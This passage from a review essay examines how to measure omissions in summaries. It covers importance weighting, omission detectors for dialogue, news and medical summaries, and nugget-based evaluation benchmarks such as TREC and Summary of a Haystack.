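Weights should matter more when someone compares two individual summaries, but adding up the penalties can rank them wrongly. Schumacher and colleagues compare a summary that omits only a patient's swollen ankles, a critical fact, with one that omits five lesser facts about a patient called Martha. They consider this a case where the weights sort the summaries sensibly. However, Martha's five omissions score 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, a total of 1.7, while omitting the swollen ankles scores 1, so Martha's summary ranks as the worse one. Ten trivial omissions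 also add up to the same penalty as one critical omission. Reporting the number of critical omissions separately would avoid both problems.

Three doctors checked 330 of the model's decisions. They agreed with it 80% of the time on whether a fact was missing and 89.3% of the time on how important the fact was. The second figure may be inflated. The appendix gives two conflicting accounts of which answers the doctors saw in advance, and in one of them the doctors were shown GPT-4's importance grade and only had to change it if they disagreed. All three doctors also graded 51 other facts, and Cohen's kappa for agreement on importance was between 0.62 and 0.68 for each pair of doctors. Kappa, like alpha, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

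The larger limitation is that the method weights facts by their use in diagnosis. A penicillin allergy belongs in this section of the note and matters a great deal to whoever writes the prescription. But it rarely changes which diseases a doctor suspects, so the method could give it the lowest weight.

### Writing down what "critical" means

Fox and colleagues had two leading models grade the same facts as critical, supporting or peripheral. Their grades hardly agreed without written criteria (kappa 0.177, 95% interval 0.04 to 0.31), but agreement rose to 0.662 (0.59 to 0.73) with a written rubric.

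The graders and the items changed along with the rubric. The first pair of graders were successive models from one family and graded 171 items, while the second pair came from different families and graded 683. Models from one family should normally agree more, so the change of graders probably didn't produce the improvement. The different items might have raised or lowered agreement. The size of the rubric's effect is therefore uncertain, but with an increase this large, it's hard to believe the rubric had no effect.

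The rubric changed the grades. When the same family of models graded with and without it, the two sets of grades had a kappa of only 0.39, and the grades given with the rubric were more severe. Agreement between models also doesn't show that their grades are right. A clinician not involved in the study applied the rubric to 12 findings from a related audit and gave 9 of them the same grade. A physician co-author regraded 20 different findings and gave 16 the same grade. That makes 25 exact matches out of 32, and the other 7 were one grade apart. This is encouraging, but 32 findings are few, and both clinicians applied a definition of importance that someone else had written.

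### A formula for importance

Peyrard (2018), in *A Simple Theoretical Model of Importance for Summarization*, derives importance from two quantities: how prominent a fact is in the source, and how well the reader already knows it. Let dᵢ be the share of the source devoted to fact i, and kᵢ the share of the reader's background knowledge that it accounts for. Each set of shares adds up to 1. Peyrard requires that, between two equally prominent facts, the less familiar one should matter more, and that between two equally familiar facts, the more prominent one should. He adds two technical conditions, that the information should add up in the way standard information theory requires and that the importance values should sum to 1. The only formulas that meet all four conditions have the form

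importanceᵢ = (1/C) × dᵢ^α / kᵢ^β

where α and β set how much prominence and novelty count, and C makes the values sum to 1.

For example, a hospital record might cover a patient's diabetes (d = 0.4), her smoking (0.3) and a new drug dose (0.3). Her family doctor knows about the diabetes (k = 0.6), has some idea of the smoking (0.3) and has barely heard of the new dose (0.1). With α and β set to 1, importance is proportional to d/k. The ratios are 0.67, 1 and 3, which give importance values of 0.14, 0.21 and 0.64. The diabetes takes up the most space in the record but matters least to this reader. For a doctor who has never met the patient, k might be 1/3 for each fact. The importance values would then be 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the diabetes would rank first.

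In Peyrard's account, the distribution of content in a good summary matches these values as closely as possible. He measures the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Minimising this divergence is equivalent to making the summary relevant to the source and informative to the reader while avoiding repetition. The formula can also describe disagreement about content. There are few good summaries when one fact has nearly all the importance, and many equally good ones when many facts have similar values.

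Peyrard tested the idea on news summaries from two evaluation campaigns, using single words as a crude substitute for facts. For ordinary summaries, his score's rank correlation with human Pyramid scores was 0.294, compared with 0.225 for the best existing method he tried. But he assumed the reader knew every word in the source equally well. Dividing by the same k for every word leaves importance proportional to prominence, so this result can't support the part of the theory about the reader. Update summaries were a better test, because their reader had already seen ten earlier articles. On these, his score's correlation was only very slightly higher than the best existing method's, at 0.211 compared with 0.205.

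The formula has no term for the consequences of not knowing something. A fatal allergy that the record mentions once has a low d if d measures frequency. Peyrard allows other readings of d, such as a fact's contribution to the overall meaning, and suggests representing a reader's interests by lowering k for the facts they care about. The theory shows where a judgement about the reader enters the calculation, but someone still has to make that judgement by choosing those values.

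### What models treat as important

Having a model decide what a summary should contain would be convenient. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* compares two ways to measure what a model treats as important. One is to check which questions its summaries still answer under a length limit. The other is to ask it to rate the same questions for importance from 1 to 5.

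Each model's summaries were very consistent from run to run. Importance scores derived from repeated runs correlated at 0.96 or more. The choice of individual claims varied somewhat more, with agreement between runs of about 0.75 to 0.80. A new summary from the same model will probably omit most of the same things, so summarising a document again is a poor way to recover a missing fact.

The ratings that models gave when asked were much less stable and didn't match the models' own summaries well. The correlation ranged from 0.12 for OLMo, a small open model, to 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini, so asking a model what matters doesn't reliably show what it will leave out.

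Neither measure matched the experts closely. GPT-4o's ratings had a correlation of 0.53 with the experts' ratings, compared with 0.25 for the importance scores from its summaries and 0.22 for a baseline that picked sentences at random. The summaries were 200 words long and the documents sometimes only about 300, so even random selection would have kept much of the content. The experts rated types of question, such as "What was the main intervention?", rather than facts in a particular document. The practical lesson for listing key facts is to ask the model directly which facts matter instead of inferring their importance from what it tends to write. Newer models may come closer to the experts.

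### Who should decide

Identifying the facts a source establishes mostly takes careful reading, and the extraction results suggest that models can do it well. Which facts matter depends on what the reader will do next, so the person who will act on the summary, or who is responsible for the result, should decide. That person can define in writing what makes a fact critical, and a model can apply the definition to each fact on the list.

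The people who list what a summary should contain should do so before they see any summaries. When workers in the RoSE study were asked for an overall opinion, they seem to have mostly favoured longer summaries. The company that sells the summariser is a poor choice to write the list, because a lenient list would make its product look better.

One objection is that readers can't foresee everything they will need to know. Nobody would put a hiking trip on a list of essential topics, but as Schumacher and colleagues point out, a patient's trip to Vermont could be critical if her doctor suspected Lyme disease, which ticks transmit. This is a good argument against fixed lists of topics, but a weaker one against a definition based on consequences, such as "any fact that would change the treatment or the list of possible diagnoses", because the model applies the definition to facts it found in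 the source. The definition would still miss the trip if nobody thought of Lyme disease.

Different readers also need different facts, as the pharmacist and the family doctor do in the hospital example. If two of four reference writers write for the pharmacist and two for the family doctor, the Pyramid method gives the new dose and the blood test a weight of 2 each, which matches neither reader's needs. If one summary has to serve both readers, it is better to keep a weighted list for each and check the summary against both. Choosing what to list is easier when the reader has asked a specific question, because evaluators can then list the facts, often called *nuggets*, that a good answer needs.

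## Omission detectors built for dialogue, news and medical summaries

A new summary usually comes without a reference summary to compare it with, and often without a list of key facts. In that case, an omission detector has to work from the source and the summary alone. Researchers still need examples with known omissions to train and test the detector, and how they make those examples largely determines what it can learn.

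### Labelling omitted lines in dialogue

Zou and colleagues found no dataset of omissions in dialogue summaries, so they built one called OLDS (Omission Labels for Dialogue Summarization). It combines five existing collections: online chats, everyday spoken conversations, email threads, meetings and customer-service exchanges. Each dialogue has a human-written reference summary, and six models also wrote summaries. For each model-written summary, a program labels the utterances (single turns by one speaker) whose important content it omits.

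The program first looks for the utterances that each summary draws on. At each step, it adds the utterance that most improves the word overlap between its selection and the summary. This gives a set G for the reference summary and a set C for the model's summary.

Any utterance in G but not in C counts as an omission. For an utterance u in both sets, let R(u) be the words that u shares with the reference, and M(u) the words that it shares with the model's summary, ignoring common words such as "the". If R(u) contains words that M(u) lacks, the program labels u an omission and records those words as W(u). Finally, when several utterances have the same missing words, the program keeps only the earliest.

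In the chat about May's depression, the program labels two of the sixteen utterances. One is Karen's line about her psychologist friend, which only the word comparison catches. In the other, Adam admits that he worries about May. The reference mentions that Adam and Karen "are worried that May suffers from depression", but the model's summary leaves Adam out and has only "May is depressed", which presents a suspicion as a fact. The model's summary also mentions that May refused to see a specialist, but it gets no credit for this in the labels because the reference leaves it out.

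A second example shows how word matching can go wrong. Hector cancels a party because Yuri's rabbit has died. The reference mentions that Yuri is devastated, but the model's summary doesn't. The program should label the line in which Hector says Yuri is "really upset", but that line has no matching word. Instead, it labels a line in which Niamh says she "was devastated" when her own rabbit died. The model's summary already covers Niamh's rabbit.

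Zou and colleagues also define an omission rate for a whole summary, where O is the set of labelled utterances:

omission rate = Σ |W(u)| over u in O / Σ |R(u)| over u in G

In the rabbit example, the four labelled utterances have 7 missing words, and the utterances in G share 24 words with the reference, so the rate is 7/24, or about 0.29. Because 16 of those 24 words are the names of people or rabbits, the rate depends heavily on whom a summary mentions.

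Three annotators checked the labels for 1,000 summaries, 200 from each collection. They had to reject a set of labels if it missed a critical utterance or included a needless one, and they accepted 95.4% of the sets on average. This is good evidence that the labels match the references, but the check can't detect what the references leave out. The annotators averaged 2.4 minutes per summary. Acceptance was highest for meetings (98.5%), although the meetings average more than 1,100 words and the annotators agreed least about them. They may have checked the long dialogues less closely.

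By these labels, at least 70% of the summaries from pretrained models had an omission, rising to almost 90% for meetings and customer service. The standard is strict, since one missing word is enough for a label. The summarisers were versions of BART, T5 and Pegasus, all from 2020 or earlier, so the percentages are out of date.

### Three early detectors

Zou and colleagues then trained three kinds of detector to find the labelled utterances without the reference. All three use BERT or RoBERTa, small language models that represent text as numbers. The *pairwise classifier* takes the summary with one utterance at a time and classifies that utterance as omitted or not. The *sequence labeller* takes the summary followed by the whole dialogue and labels every utterance at once. The *pointer network* takes the same input but selects omitted utterances one after another, with each selection depending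 on the earlier ones.

The table shows F1 scores out of 100 for the RoBERTa versions. The last row gives the share of omitted words that appear in the utterances the sequence labeller flagged.

| | Chats | Spoken conversations | Emails | Meetings | Customer service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise classifier | 42.85 | 41.43 | 49.05 | 37.53 | 45.14 |
| Sequence labeller | 47.49 | 44.50 | 51.01 | 41.35 | 48.55 |
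| Pointer network | 45.86 | 44.76 | 49.54 | 39.40 | 49.58 |
| Omitted words recovered | 63.97% | 58.51% | 59.04% | 52.82% | 59.27% |

The best scores are around 50. On chats, the sequence labeller missed more than half of the labelled utterances, and more than half of its flags were wrong. The pairwise classifier did worst in most cases, probably because its input excludes the rest of the conversation.

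No detector scored above 41.35 on meetings. Zou and colleagues suspect that the length of the dialogues is one reason. They also note that only 8% of the utterances in meetings are omissions, compared with about 25% in emails. That difference alone lowers F1. If a share p of utterances are omissions, a detector that flags every utterance scores 2p/(1 + p), which is about 40 for emails and 15 for meetings. The sequence labeller beat that baseline by 11 points on emails and by 26 or 27 on meetings, so it may have performed best on meetings, even though its F1 was lowest there.

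The detectors' performance also depended on the type of dialogue they were trained on. A sequence labeller trained on customer service dialogues recovered only 15% of the omitted words in meetings, compared with 53% for one trained on meetings. But one trained on the large collection of chats did better on emails (67%) than one trained on the much smaller collection of emails (59%).

### Why better summaries were harder to check

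For chats, the sequence labeller scored 55.94 on summaries by a model without pretraining, but only 38.37 on summaries by BART-large, the strongest summariser. Zou and colleagues suggest that good summarisers already include what is easy to recognise as important, so the omissions left to detect are the difficult ones.

Some of that drop comes from the scoring. Better summaries have fewer omissions, which lowers F1 as it does for meetings. The share of omitted words recovered, which false flags can't lower, fell only from 67% to 61%, so the effect is probably real but smaller than the drop in F1. It also fits Fu and colleagues' finding that models have more trouble finding deleted lines when there are fewer of them. Either way, these detectors would probably score below their published results on summaries by current models.

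Zou and colleagues also tested whether flagging omissions helps to repair a summary. They gave a second model the faulty summary, the omitted utterances and the rest of the dialogue, and trained it to write the reference summary. With correct labels, the repaired summaries were much better. On chats and spoken conversations, even the repaired summaries of T5-small, one of the weaker models, scored higher than BART-large's original summaries. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that this is an upper limit. The labels come from the reference summary, so they reveal part of what the second model is trained to write.

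They then corrupted the labels by either removing correct flags, adding wrong ones, or gradually swapping flagged utterances with unflagged ones. Adding wrong flags did more harm than removing correct ones. Zou and colleagues don't test why, but it may be because the repair model can still find a missed utterance in the rest of the dialogue, while a wrong flag directs it to add something that the reference leaves out. Missing flags could do more harm than wrong ones when a person reviews them, because people can dismiss a wrong flag quickly but may never notice an omission that wasn't flagged.

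### Later studies of dialogue

*DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues, 2026) used a more recent summariser, Llama-3.3-70B, on 192 conversations between people and AI assistants. Annotators compared each summary with the conversation itself rather than with a reference summary. They found that 29.7% of the summaries omitted at least one whole turn and 73.4% omitted some detail, however small.

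Ramnath and colleagues call the second standard unrealistic and leave definitions between the two extremes to later work, because what is necessary depends on the user. Neither figure measures how often a summary lacked something its reader needed, since even a whole omitted turn may be unimportant. The summaries most often omitted turns from the middle of the conversation. In OLDS, omissions were spread throughout the dialogue, but the two studies used different models, conversations and definitions.

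Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, detect an omission by changing the source. Suppose that in a meeting someone mentions that nearly three quarters of primary schools performed well. The researchers change this to "two thirds" and measure how probable a language model makes the same summary before and after the change. If the summary includes the original figure, it now fits the source less well, and its probability should fall. If it omits the figure, its probability should barely move. Let ℓ(S | X) be the average log-probability per token of summary S given source X, and let X′ be the altered source. The drop is

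Δ = ℓ(S | X) − ℓ(S | X′)

A small Δ suggests an omission. Averaging over up to three different alterations makes the result less dependent on any one of them.

The test used 80 pairs of meeting summaries. In each pair, one summary included a given fact and the other omitted it. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a random summary with an omission gets a higher omission score than a random summary without one. Random guessing would score 0.5. With four small open models, the method scored between 0.764 and 0.825, compared with 0.640 for the best method that only compared texts.

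However, a summary's probability also changes when someone rephrases a fact without altering its meaning. When Karkehabadi and colleagues subtracted that effect from the version that uses a single alteration, its scores fell from 0.713–0.779 to 0.591–0.624, so much of the signal seems to come from wording. The method also needs someone to supply the fact, so it can help check a list of key facts but can't write the list.

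### Ten articles on the same story

News summaries often draw on several articles that report different things. *Embrace Divergence for Richer Insights* (Huang, Laban and colleagues, 2023) examines whether summaries include the range of answers that different articles give to the same question. Its dataset covers 245 news stories, most from March 2023, with ten articles on each.

GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the questions and extracted the answers from each article. Each question had to have varied answers and be answerable from at least 30% of the articles. Another model grouped answers with the same meaning, and people removed the invalid ones. On average, a story had 2.49 questions, each with 3.41 groups of answers. Human raters then judged which answers each summary covered and whether the articles supported each of its sentences.

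| Summariser | Sentences supported | Answers covered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 95.63% | 36.58% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo-16K | 98.44% | 35.66% |
| LongChat-7B-16K | 92.49% | 30.04% |
| Vicuna-7B | 78.42% | 13.36% |

Almost every sentence by the two best summarisers was true, but their summaries left out nearly two thirds of the listed answers. The version of GPT-4 used couldn't read all ten articles at once, so it summarised five selected sentences from each, which may explain some of its omissions.

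In a small trial, the step that extracts the list of answers found only 64.6% of those it should have found. The list also gives every answer equal weight. One question is about the broader implications of insulin prices for the healthcare system, and one of the listed answers is that companies might not keep choosing people over profits. Huang and colleagues give an example of poor coverage, a summary that reports price cuts of 70% to 78% and a monthly cap of $35 for Medicare patients. Many readers would probably prefer this price information to the answer about profits.

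The summaries seemed to draw mostly on the first and last articles, and they covered an answer more often when more articles contained it. Answers to "how" and "what" questions were missing more often than answers to "why" and "where" questions. GPT-4 scored the summaries for these comparisons, and its best method of rating coverage had a rank correlation of only 0.37 with human ratings, so the patterns are plausible but uncertain. All the summarisers date from 2023.

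### Missing context in news answers

In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a newer study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries rated how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered 30 questions about the news. One criterion was whether an answer gave enough context, or enough of the relevant perspectives, for a non-expert to understand it.

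Of 2,709 answers, 14% had a significant problem with context, and another 31% or so had a lesser one. Copilot had significant problems in 23% of its answers, compared with 10% to 13% for the other three assistants. The Swedish broadcaster SVT thought Copilot's rate was probably higher because it gave the shortest answers.

In one answer, ChatGPT wrote that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024. According to its source, researchers had enough information to investigate only 29 of the 219 events, and climate change had intensified 25 of those. Leaving out that detail made the share look like 11% instead of about 86%. In another case, an Italian journalist asked Copilot about the recovery of a sunken yacht, the *Bayesian*. Copilot's answer left out the death of a diver almost a month earlier, which had delayed the work considerably. A reader could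 have spotted the first problem by looking up the figure in the source, but nothing in the second answer pointed to what was missing.

The assistants searched the web, so the journalists had no fixed source to check answers against and relied partly on what they already knew about a story. The rate of significant context problems ranged from 4% to 24% across the participating broadcasters, and the EBU says some of this variation may come from differences in how strictly journalists applied the criteria. The answers came from the free versions of the assistants in May and June 2025, so the rates for current versions may be different. The rates also aren't comparable with the figures from Huang and colleagues, who counted missing answers whether or not their absence would mislead anyone.

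### EmbedKDECheck and the density of words

Privacy rules often prevent French hospitals from sending records to an outside company's model. Oukelmoun, Semmar and colleagues therefore designed EmbedKDECheck, a detector that runs on an ordinary computer without a large language model (*Detecting Omissions in LLM-Generated Medical Summaries*, 2025).

The detector represents each word by an *embedding*, a list of numbers that places words with similar uses close together. Two small word models, adapted to 32 million words of hospital text, supply the embeddings. After reducing the number of dimensions, the detector estimates how densely the summary's words fill each region of this space. The method, *kernel density estimation*, places a bell-shaped curve over each of the summary's n words and averages the curves:

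density(x) = (1/n) × Σ K_h(x − xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the position of a summary word, K_h is the curve and h is its width. The density is high near many summary words and low far away from them. Each source word x then gets an anomaly score:

score(x) = lowest density at any summary word / density(x)

A score above 1 means the source word is in a sparser region than any word in the summary. The summary's overall score is the highest score of any source word, and the detector flags the summary if that score exceeds a threshold.

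Oukelmoun and colleagues give the example of a patient who "underwent hepatectomy and showed no postoperative infection", which a summary reduces to "The patient underwent surgery." Suppose the lowest density at any summary word is 0.02. A density of 0.10 at "patient" would give a score of 0.2, while a density of 0.001 at "infection" would give a score of 20, probably enough to flag the summary. The reviewer can also see from the high score which word to look for.

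To test the detector, Oukelmoun and colleagues had GPT-4 write variants of 50 anonymised and slightly altered reports, which gave them 674 synthetic reports in French. GPT-4 then wrote two summaries of each, one from the full report and one from a copy after a program had deleted about half the sentences at random. This produced 1,348 pairs of report and summary, half of them labelled as containing omissions. Two surgeons judged 90 of the pairs without seeing the labels, and their judgements matched the labels 95% of the time.

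EmbedKDECheck caught 88% of the summaries with omissions, with a precision of 0.93 and an F1 of 0.91. Since half of the summaries have omissions, this implies a false-alarm rate of about 7%, within the 10% that Fox and colleagues accept as usable. When the researchers prompted GPT-4 to reason about omissions and give a yes-or-no answer, it caught 99%, but its precision of 0.68 implies a false-alarm rate of about 47%. (Prompted judges can also miss omissions. Those tested by Fox and colleagues could barely tell notes with omissions from intact ones.) The next-best method, which compared each summary with eight others by GPT-4, had an F1 of 0.85. The published results contain at least one error, since GPT-3.5's F1 on the yes-or-no prompt appears as 0.51 but its precision and recall imply 0.79.

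These results come from an unusually easy test. A summary of half a report probably lacks whole topics, while a real summary may lack only one allergy or dose. Oukelmoun and colleagues deleted this much because smaller deletions often left only minor omissions or none. A simple check of the summary's length might also have done well, but they don't report one.

Karkehabadi and colleagues adapted EmbedKDECheck to English and ran it on their 80 pairs of meeting summaries, where only one summary in each pair lacked the chosen fact. It scored 0.501, which is chance. This suggests that the original's F1 of 0.91 won't carry over to other settings without further work. It doesn't show that the original would fail on French medical summaries with a single omission, because they tested their own adaptation, in a different language and on a different subject.

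### What an anomaly score can know about importance

The anomaly score measures how far a source word is from the words in the summary. This distance doesn't necessarily reflect how much the reader needs the fact. For example, a summary might leave out a patient's penicillin allergy but mention a nut allergy and another antibiotic that the patient tolerated. "Penicillin" and "allergy" would then both be close to words in the summary and would probably get low scores. A doubled dose left out of the summary could also go undetected if the summary names the drug.

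The opposite error is also possible. In the example from Schumacher and colleagues, Stephanie's two cheeseburgers matter very little to her diagnosis, but "cheeseburgers" is probably far from anything in a summary about her heart and blood. Because the overall score is the highest score of any single word, one unusual but trivial word can cause a complete summary to be flagged.

The threshold might indirectly reflect some information about importance, because Oukelmoun and colleagues chose it using labelled examples, and a complete summary might tend to leave out only words that are close to the ones it keeps. But the deletions in their dataset were random, so a summary could get the omission label whether the lost sentences were vital or trivial. Good results on these labels therefore can't show that the detector recognises important facts. It may still be useful as a first check for summaries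 that have lost a whole topic, since it takes little compute.

A detector needs another source of information to judge importance. Lin and colleagues train theirs on past hospital summaries, and it costs $0.03 to $0.13 per summary and takes less than 20 seconds. Past summaries reflect clinicians' judgement of what matters, which a density score lacks, but they also reflect clinicians' habits. If doctors at a hospital have regularly left out something their colleagues needed, the detector will learn to treat it as unimportant.

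## Coverage when the summary must answer a question

When a summary must answer a question, it has fewer key facts to cover, because it can leave out whatever doesn't help to answer the question. For example, one reader of the minutes of a council meeting about a plan to close a library might ask how much the closure will save, while another might ask what will happen to the staff.

| Fact in the minutes | "How much will closing the library save?" | "What will happen to the staff?" |
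|---|---|---|
| 1. The closure would save £180,000 a year | required | not required |
| 2. That figure ignores a replacement mobile library, at £60,000 a year | debatable | not required |
| 3. Six people work at the library | not required | required |
| 4. The council would offer all six jobs at the central library | not required | required |
| 5. The central library will move 20 miles away next year | not required | debatable |
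| 6. The council has postponed its vote on the closure until September | debatable | debatable |

Facts 2 and 5 are background that the readers didn't ask for, probably because they didn't know about it. A summary that gives the first reader only the £180,000 figure answers her question, but she will overestimate the saving by half. Fact 6 undermines both questions, since each assumes the library will close.

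Sparck Jones's test for book reviews helps here: a fact belongs in the summary if leaving it out would change what the reader does. By that test, fact 6 belongs in both summaries, and facts 2 and 5 probably belong in one each. But applying the test requires reading all the minutes, because someone who only searched them for "savings" could easily miss the postponement.

### Questions about meetings and stories

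*QMSum* (Zhong, Yin and colleagues, 2021) contains 1,808 pairs of questions and summaries from 232 meetings of product designers, academics and parliamentary committees. Annotators noted each meeting's main topics, wrote questions from a list of templates and marked the passages relevant to each question. These passages had to exceed 10 turns or 200 words, so that nobody could answer by copying a phrase. Answers were 50 to 150 words long for general questions and 20 to 100 for specific ones.

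The meetings average about 9,000 words, so the marked passages save a checker a lot of reading. But a checker who reads only those passages will miss any relevant fact that comes up elsewhere, such as a postponement announced under another agenda item. The summarisers that Zhong and colleagues built can miss facts in the same way, because one model selects the relevant turns and a second writes the summary from those turns alone.

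Each question in that dataset has one reference summary, whereas *SQuALITY* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2022) provides four for each of its 500 questions about 100 science fiction stories. The people who wrote the questions and summaries read the whole story, and each question had to draw on several parts of it. They then ranked each other's summaries, partly on whether the summaries included all the relevant details.

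Two answers to the same question shared only 33% of their distinct words on average, compared with 27% for answers to different questions about the same story. One question was about what a story's Crime Prevention Association is and does. All four answers mention its devices or surveillance, but their openings include different details, such as robot bartenders that limit drinking and hospital treatment that leads to a good job.

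The writers may have worded the same facts differently, so low word overlap doesn't prove that they chose different facts. But raters who knew the stories considered these varied human answers nearly complete, giving them an average of 88.8 out of 100 for coverage. Even a narrow question seems to allow several good selections of facts, and a check against a single reference would count some legitimate choices as omissions.

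The two models tested, both versions of BART, scored 15.6 and 24.3. The lower-scoring one received only about the first fifth of each story, so it was bound to omit most of the plot.

### Key points for a topic

In *TofuEval*, Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues (2024) measured completeness against a list of key points instead of a reference summary. They took 50 broadcast interviews and 50 city council meetings, had a model name three topics in each, and asked five models to summarize each topic in under 50 words. For each topic, one annotator listed the key points that an ideal summary would include and then checked each summary for them. A summary's completeness score is the share of those points it covers, with all points weighted equally.

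In the table, the first figure in each pair is for interviews and the second for council meetings.

| Summariser | Average words | Completeness | Summaries with a commission error |
|---|---|---|---|
| WizardLM-7B | 44 / 51 | 0.53 / 0.61 | 51% / 41% |
| Vicuna-7B | 65 / 72 | 0.64 / 0.72 | 47% / 44% |
| WizardLM-13B | 70 / 73 | 0.69 / 0.75 | 39% / 44% |
| WizardLM-30B | 69 / 66 | 0.72 / 0.75 | 40% / 37% |
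| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 57 / 53 | 0.70 / 0.74 | 24% / 15% |

These 2023 models left out between a quarter and a half of the key points. Some omissions may have been unavoidable, because an annotator could list more points than would fit in 50 words. Completeness was also a poor guide to accuracy. WizardLM-30B and GPT-3.5-Turbo were about equally complete, but WizardLM-30B's summaries contained commission errors far more often.

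Tang and colleagues had also tried asking annotators to rate completeness from 1 to 5 without first listing the key points. The annotators' idea of an ideal summary changed with the summaries they had just read, so they had to keep revising earlier ratings. This is good evidence for writing the list first. However, the method still depends on one person's choice of key points, and because each topic had only one annotator, we don't know how much another would have agreed.

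About a quarter of the topics were marginal: the conversation barely touched on them. On these, the share of summaries with a commission error rose from 37% to 46% for interviews and from 30% to 44% for council meetings. Most of the models added unsupported information, while GPT-3.5-Turbo more often went off topic and occasionally wrote that the document didn't discuss the subject. Saying that the document doesn't discuss the subject is the right response when a question is based on something that isn't in the source, but a summary scored against a list of key points gets no credit for it unless the annotator included it in the list.

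### Planting the facts

An evaluator who writes the sources can know in advance what a summary of them should contain. In *Summary of a Haystack*, Laban, Fabbri and colleagues (2024) first drew up a list of specific facts, called *insights*. They then had models write ten collections of about 100 documents each, either conversations or news articles, with each insight planted in at least five documents. A summariser had to answer a question about one subtopic in bullet points and cite the documents that supported each point.

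Each insight scores 100 if the summary fully includes it, 50 if the summary partly includes it and 0 if the summary omits it. The coverage score is the average of these scores. In one example, students discuss exam stress. The summary includes the advice to take a 5-minute break after every 25 minutes of study (100). It mentions a meditation app but not that a student uses it for 15 minutes each morning (50), and it omits another student's breathing exercises (0). Its coverage is (100 + 50 + 0) / 3 = 50.

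Laban and colleagues report that people scored 56.1 on a joint measure of coverage and citation quality, well above the best system's 44.6. On coverage alone, some models from 2024 did about as well as the people tested at including the expected facts. People scored 74.5, while Claude 3 Opus scored 81.4 when it received the same kind of preselected relevant documents and 76.2 when it received the whole collection. GPT-4o scored 76.6 and 66.1 in the same two settings. The human estimate comes from two people who wrote ten summaries in two-hour sessions, and Laban and colleagues think the pair could have done better with more time.

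The test was easier than most real tasks because the prompt specified how many bullet points to write, and this number matched the number of insights. If a system had found only five of seven insights, the requested number therefore showed that two were missing, whereas someone answering a real question rarely knows how many facts to look for.

The repetition of insights across documents also helped. With a random 16% of the documents, Claude 3 Opus still scored 56.5. An insight that appears in five documents has about a 58% chance of appearing at least once in such a sample (1 − 0.84^5), compared with 16% for a fact that appears in only one. The benchmark is therefore a weak test of whether summaries include facts that a source mentions once, such as a drug allergy or a postponed vote.

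### Nuggets

Evaluators usually work from existing documents. Since 2003, assessors at the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), have listed the nuggets of information for each question from documents they judged relevant. A *vital* nugget must appear in a good answer, while an *okay* nugget is worth having but not essential. The assessors then check each answer for each nugget.

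In *The Great Nugget Recall*, Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025) automated both steps with GPT-4o and called the system AutoNuggetizer. The model works through the relevant passages, updating a list of up to 30 nuggets. It then labels each nugget vital or okay, and the program keeps the 20 most important. Finally, the model marks whether an answer fully supports, partly supports or doesn't support each of those 20.

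The main score counts only full matches with vital nuggets:

vital recall = vital nuggets fully matched / all vital nuggets

A second score does the same for all nuggets. The published example asks how African rulers contributed to the triangular slave trade. It shows five nuggets from the automatic list:

| Nugget | Label | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Rulers captured and sold slaves to Europeans | vital | full |
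| Rulers waged wars to capture more slaves | vital | none |
| Rulers exchanged slaves for firearms | vital | partial |
| Rulers' involvement was crucial for the trade's scale | vital | full |
| The trade led to more slavery within Africa | okay | partial |

On these five nuggets, vital recall is 2/4 = 0.5 and recall of all five is 2/5 = 0.4. Giving half credit for partial matches, as Summary of a Haystack does, would raise the scores to 0.63 and 0.6.

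The partial match for firearms looks too strict. *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Pradeep, Thakur and colleagues, 2024) includes the full answer, which says that the rulers received "gold, guns, and other goods" and exchanged captives for weapons. Counting this nugget as a full match would raise vital recall to 0.75. GPT-4o was generally stricter than people. On lists that NIST assessors had edited, it marked 27% of nuggets as fully matched and 19% as partly matched, while the assessors marked 36% and 7%.

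The choice of list can matter even more. In a sample of five nuggets from the edited list for the same question, one is labeled vital and four are labeled okay. The answer fully matches the vital nugget and doesn't match the okay ones at all, so its vital recall on this sample is 1 and its recall of all nuggets is 0.2. Both samples come from longer lists, so these aren't the answer's final scores, but they show how much a score depends on who decides what is vital.

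### How well do automatic and human scores agree?

Pradeep, Campos and colleagues compared rankings of 45 sets of answers using Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. When people edited the model's list and did the matching themselves, their ranking agreed with the fully automatic one on the order of about 94% of pairs (tau = 0.887). When people wrote the list from scratch, agreement fell to about 86% (tau = 0.727).

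The second comparison used 20 questions instead of 36, which explains part of the drop. With 20 questions, the edited lists gave 0.826. The rest of the drop may come from the editing, since assessors who start from a model's draft are likely to keep some of its choices.

Agreement was much lower on individual questions. With the edited lists, tau averaged 0.49 per question, so the automatic and human scores put about three pairs in four in the same order, compared with one in two by chance. A system's score is an average over dozens of questions, so errors on single questions partly cancel out. That doesn't help someone checking one summary, and Pradeep and colleagues call the method inadequate for diagnosing individual answers.

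Having people make the list and automating only the matching raised the average from 0.49 to 0.66. An assessor took about an hour per question to edit a list and about two and a half hours to write one, but the same list can be used for every answer to that question. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) also favours having people decide what to match and a model do the matching.

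Later TREC evaluations used longer questions. Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, describe requests of several sentences, such as one about athletes' pay, inclusion in sport and the effects of new equipment. Models split each request into at most ten parts, people reviewed them, and the evaluators assigned nuggets to the parts. Evaluators can then trace a low score to the part that an answer covered poorly. But assessors also judged a document's relevance by how many of these parts it addressed, so a document that undermined the request's premise without addressing any part could be excluded before anyone listed the nuggets.

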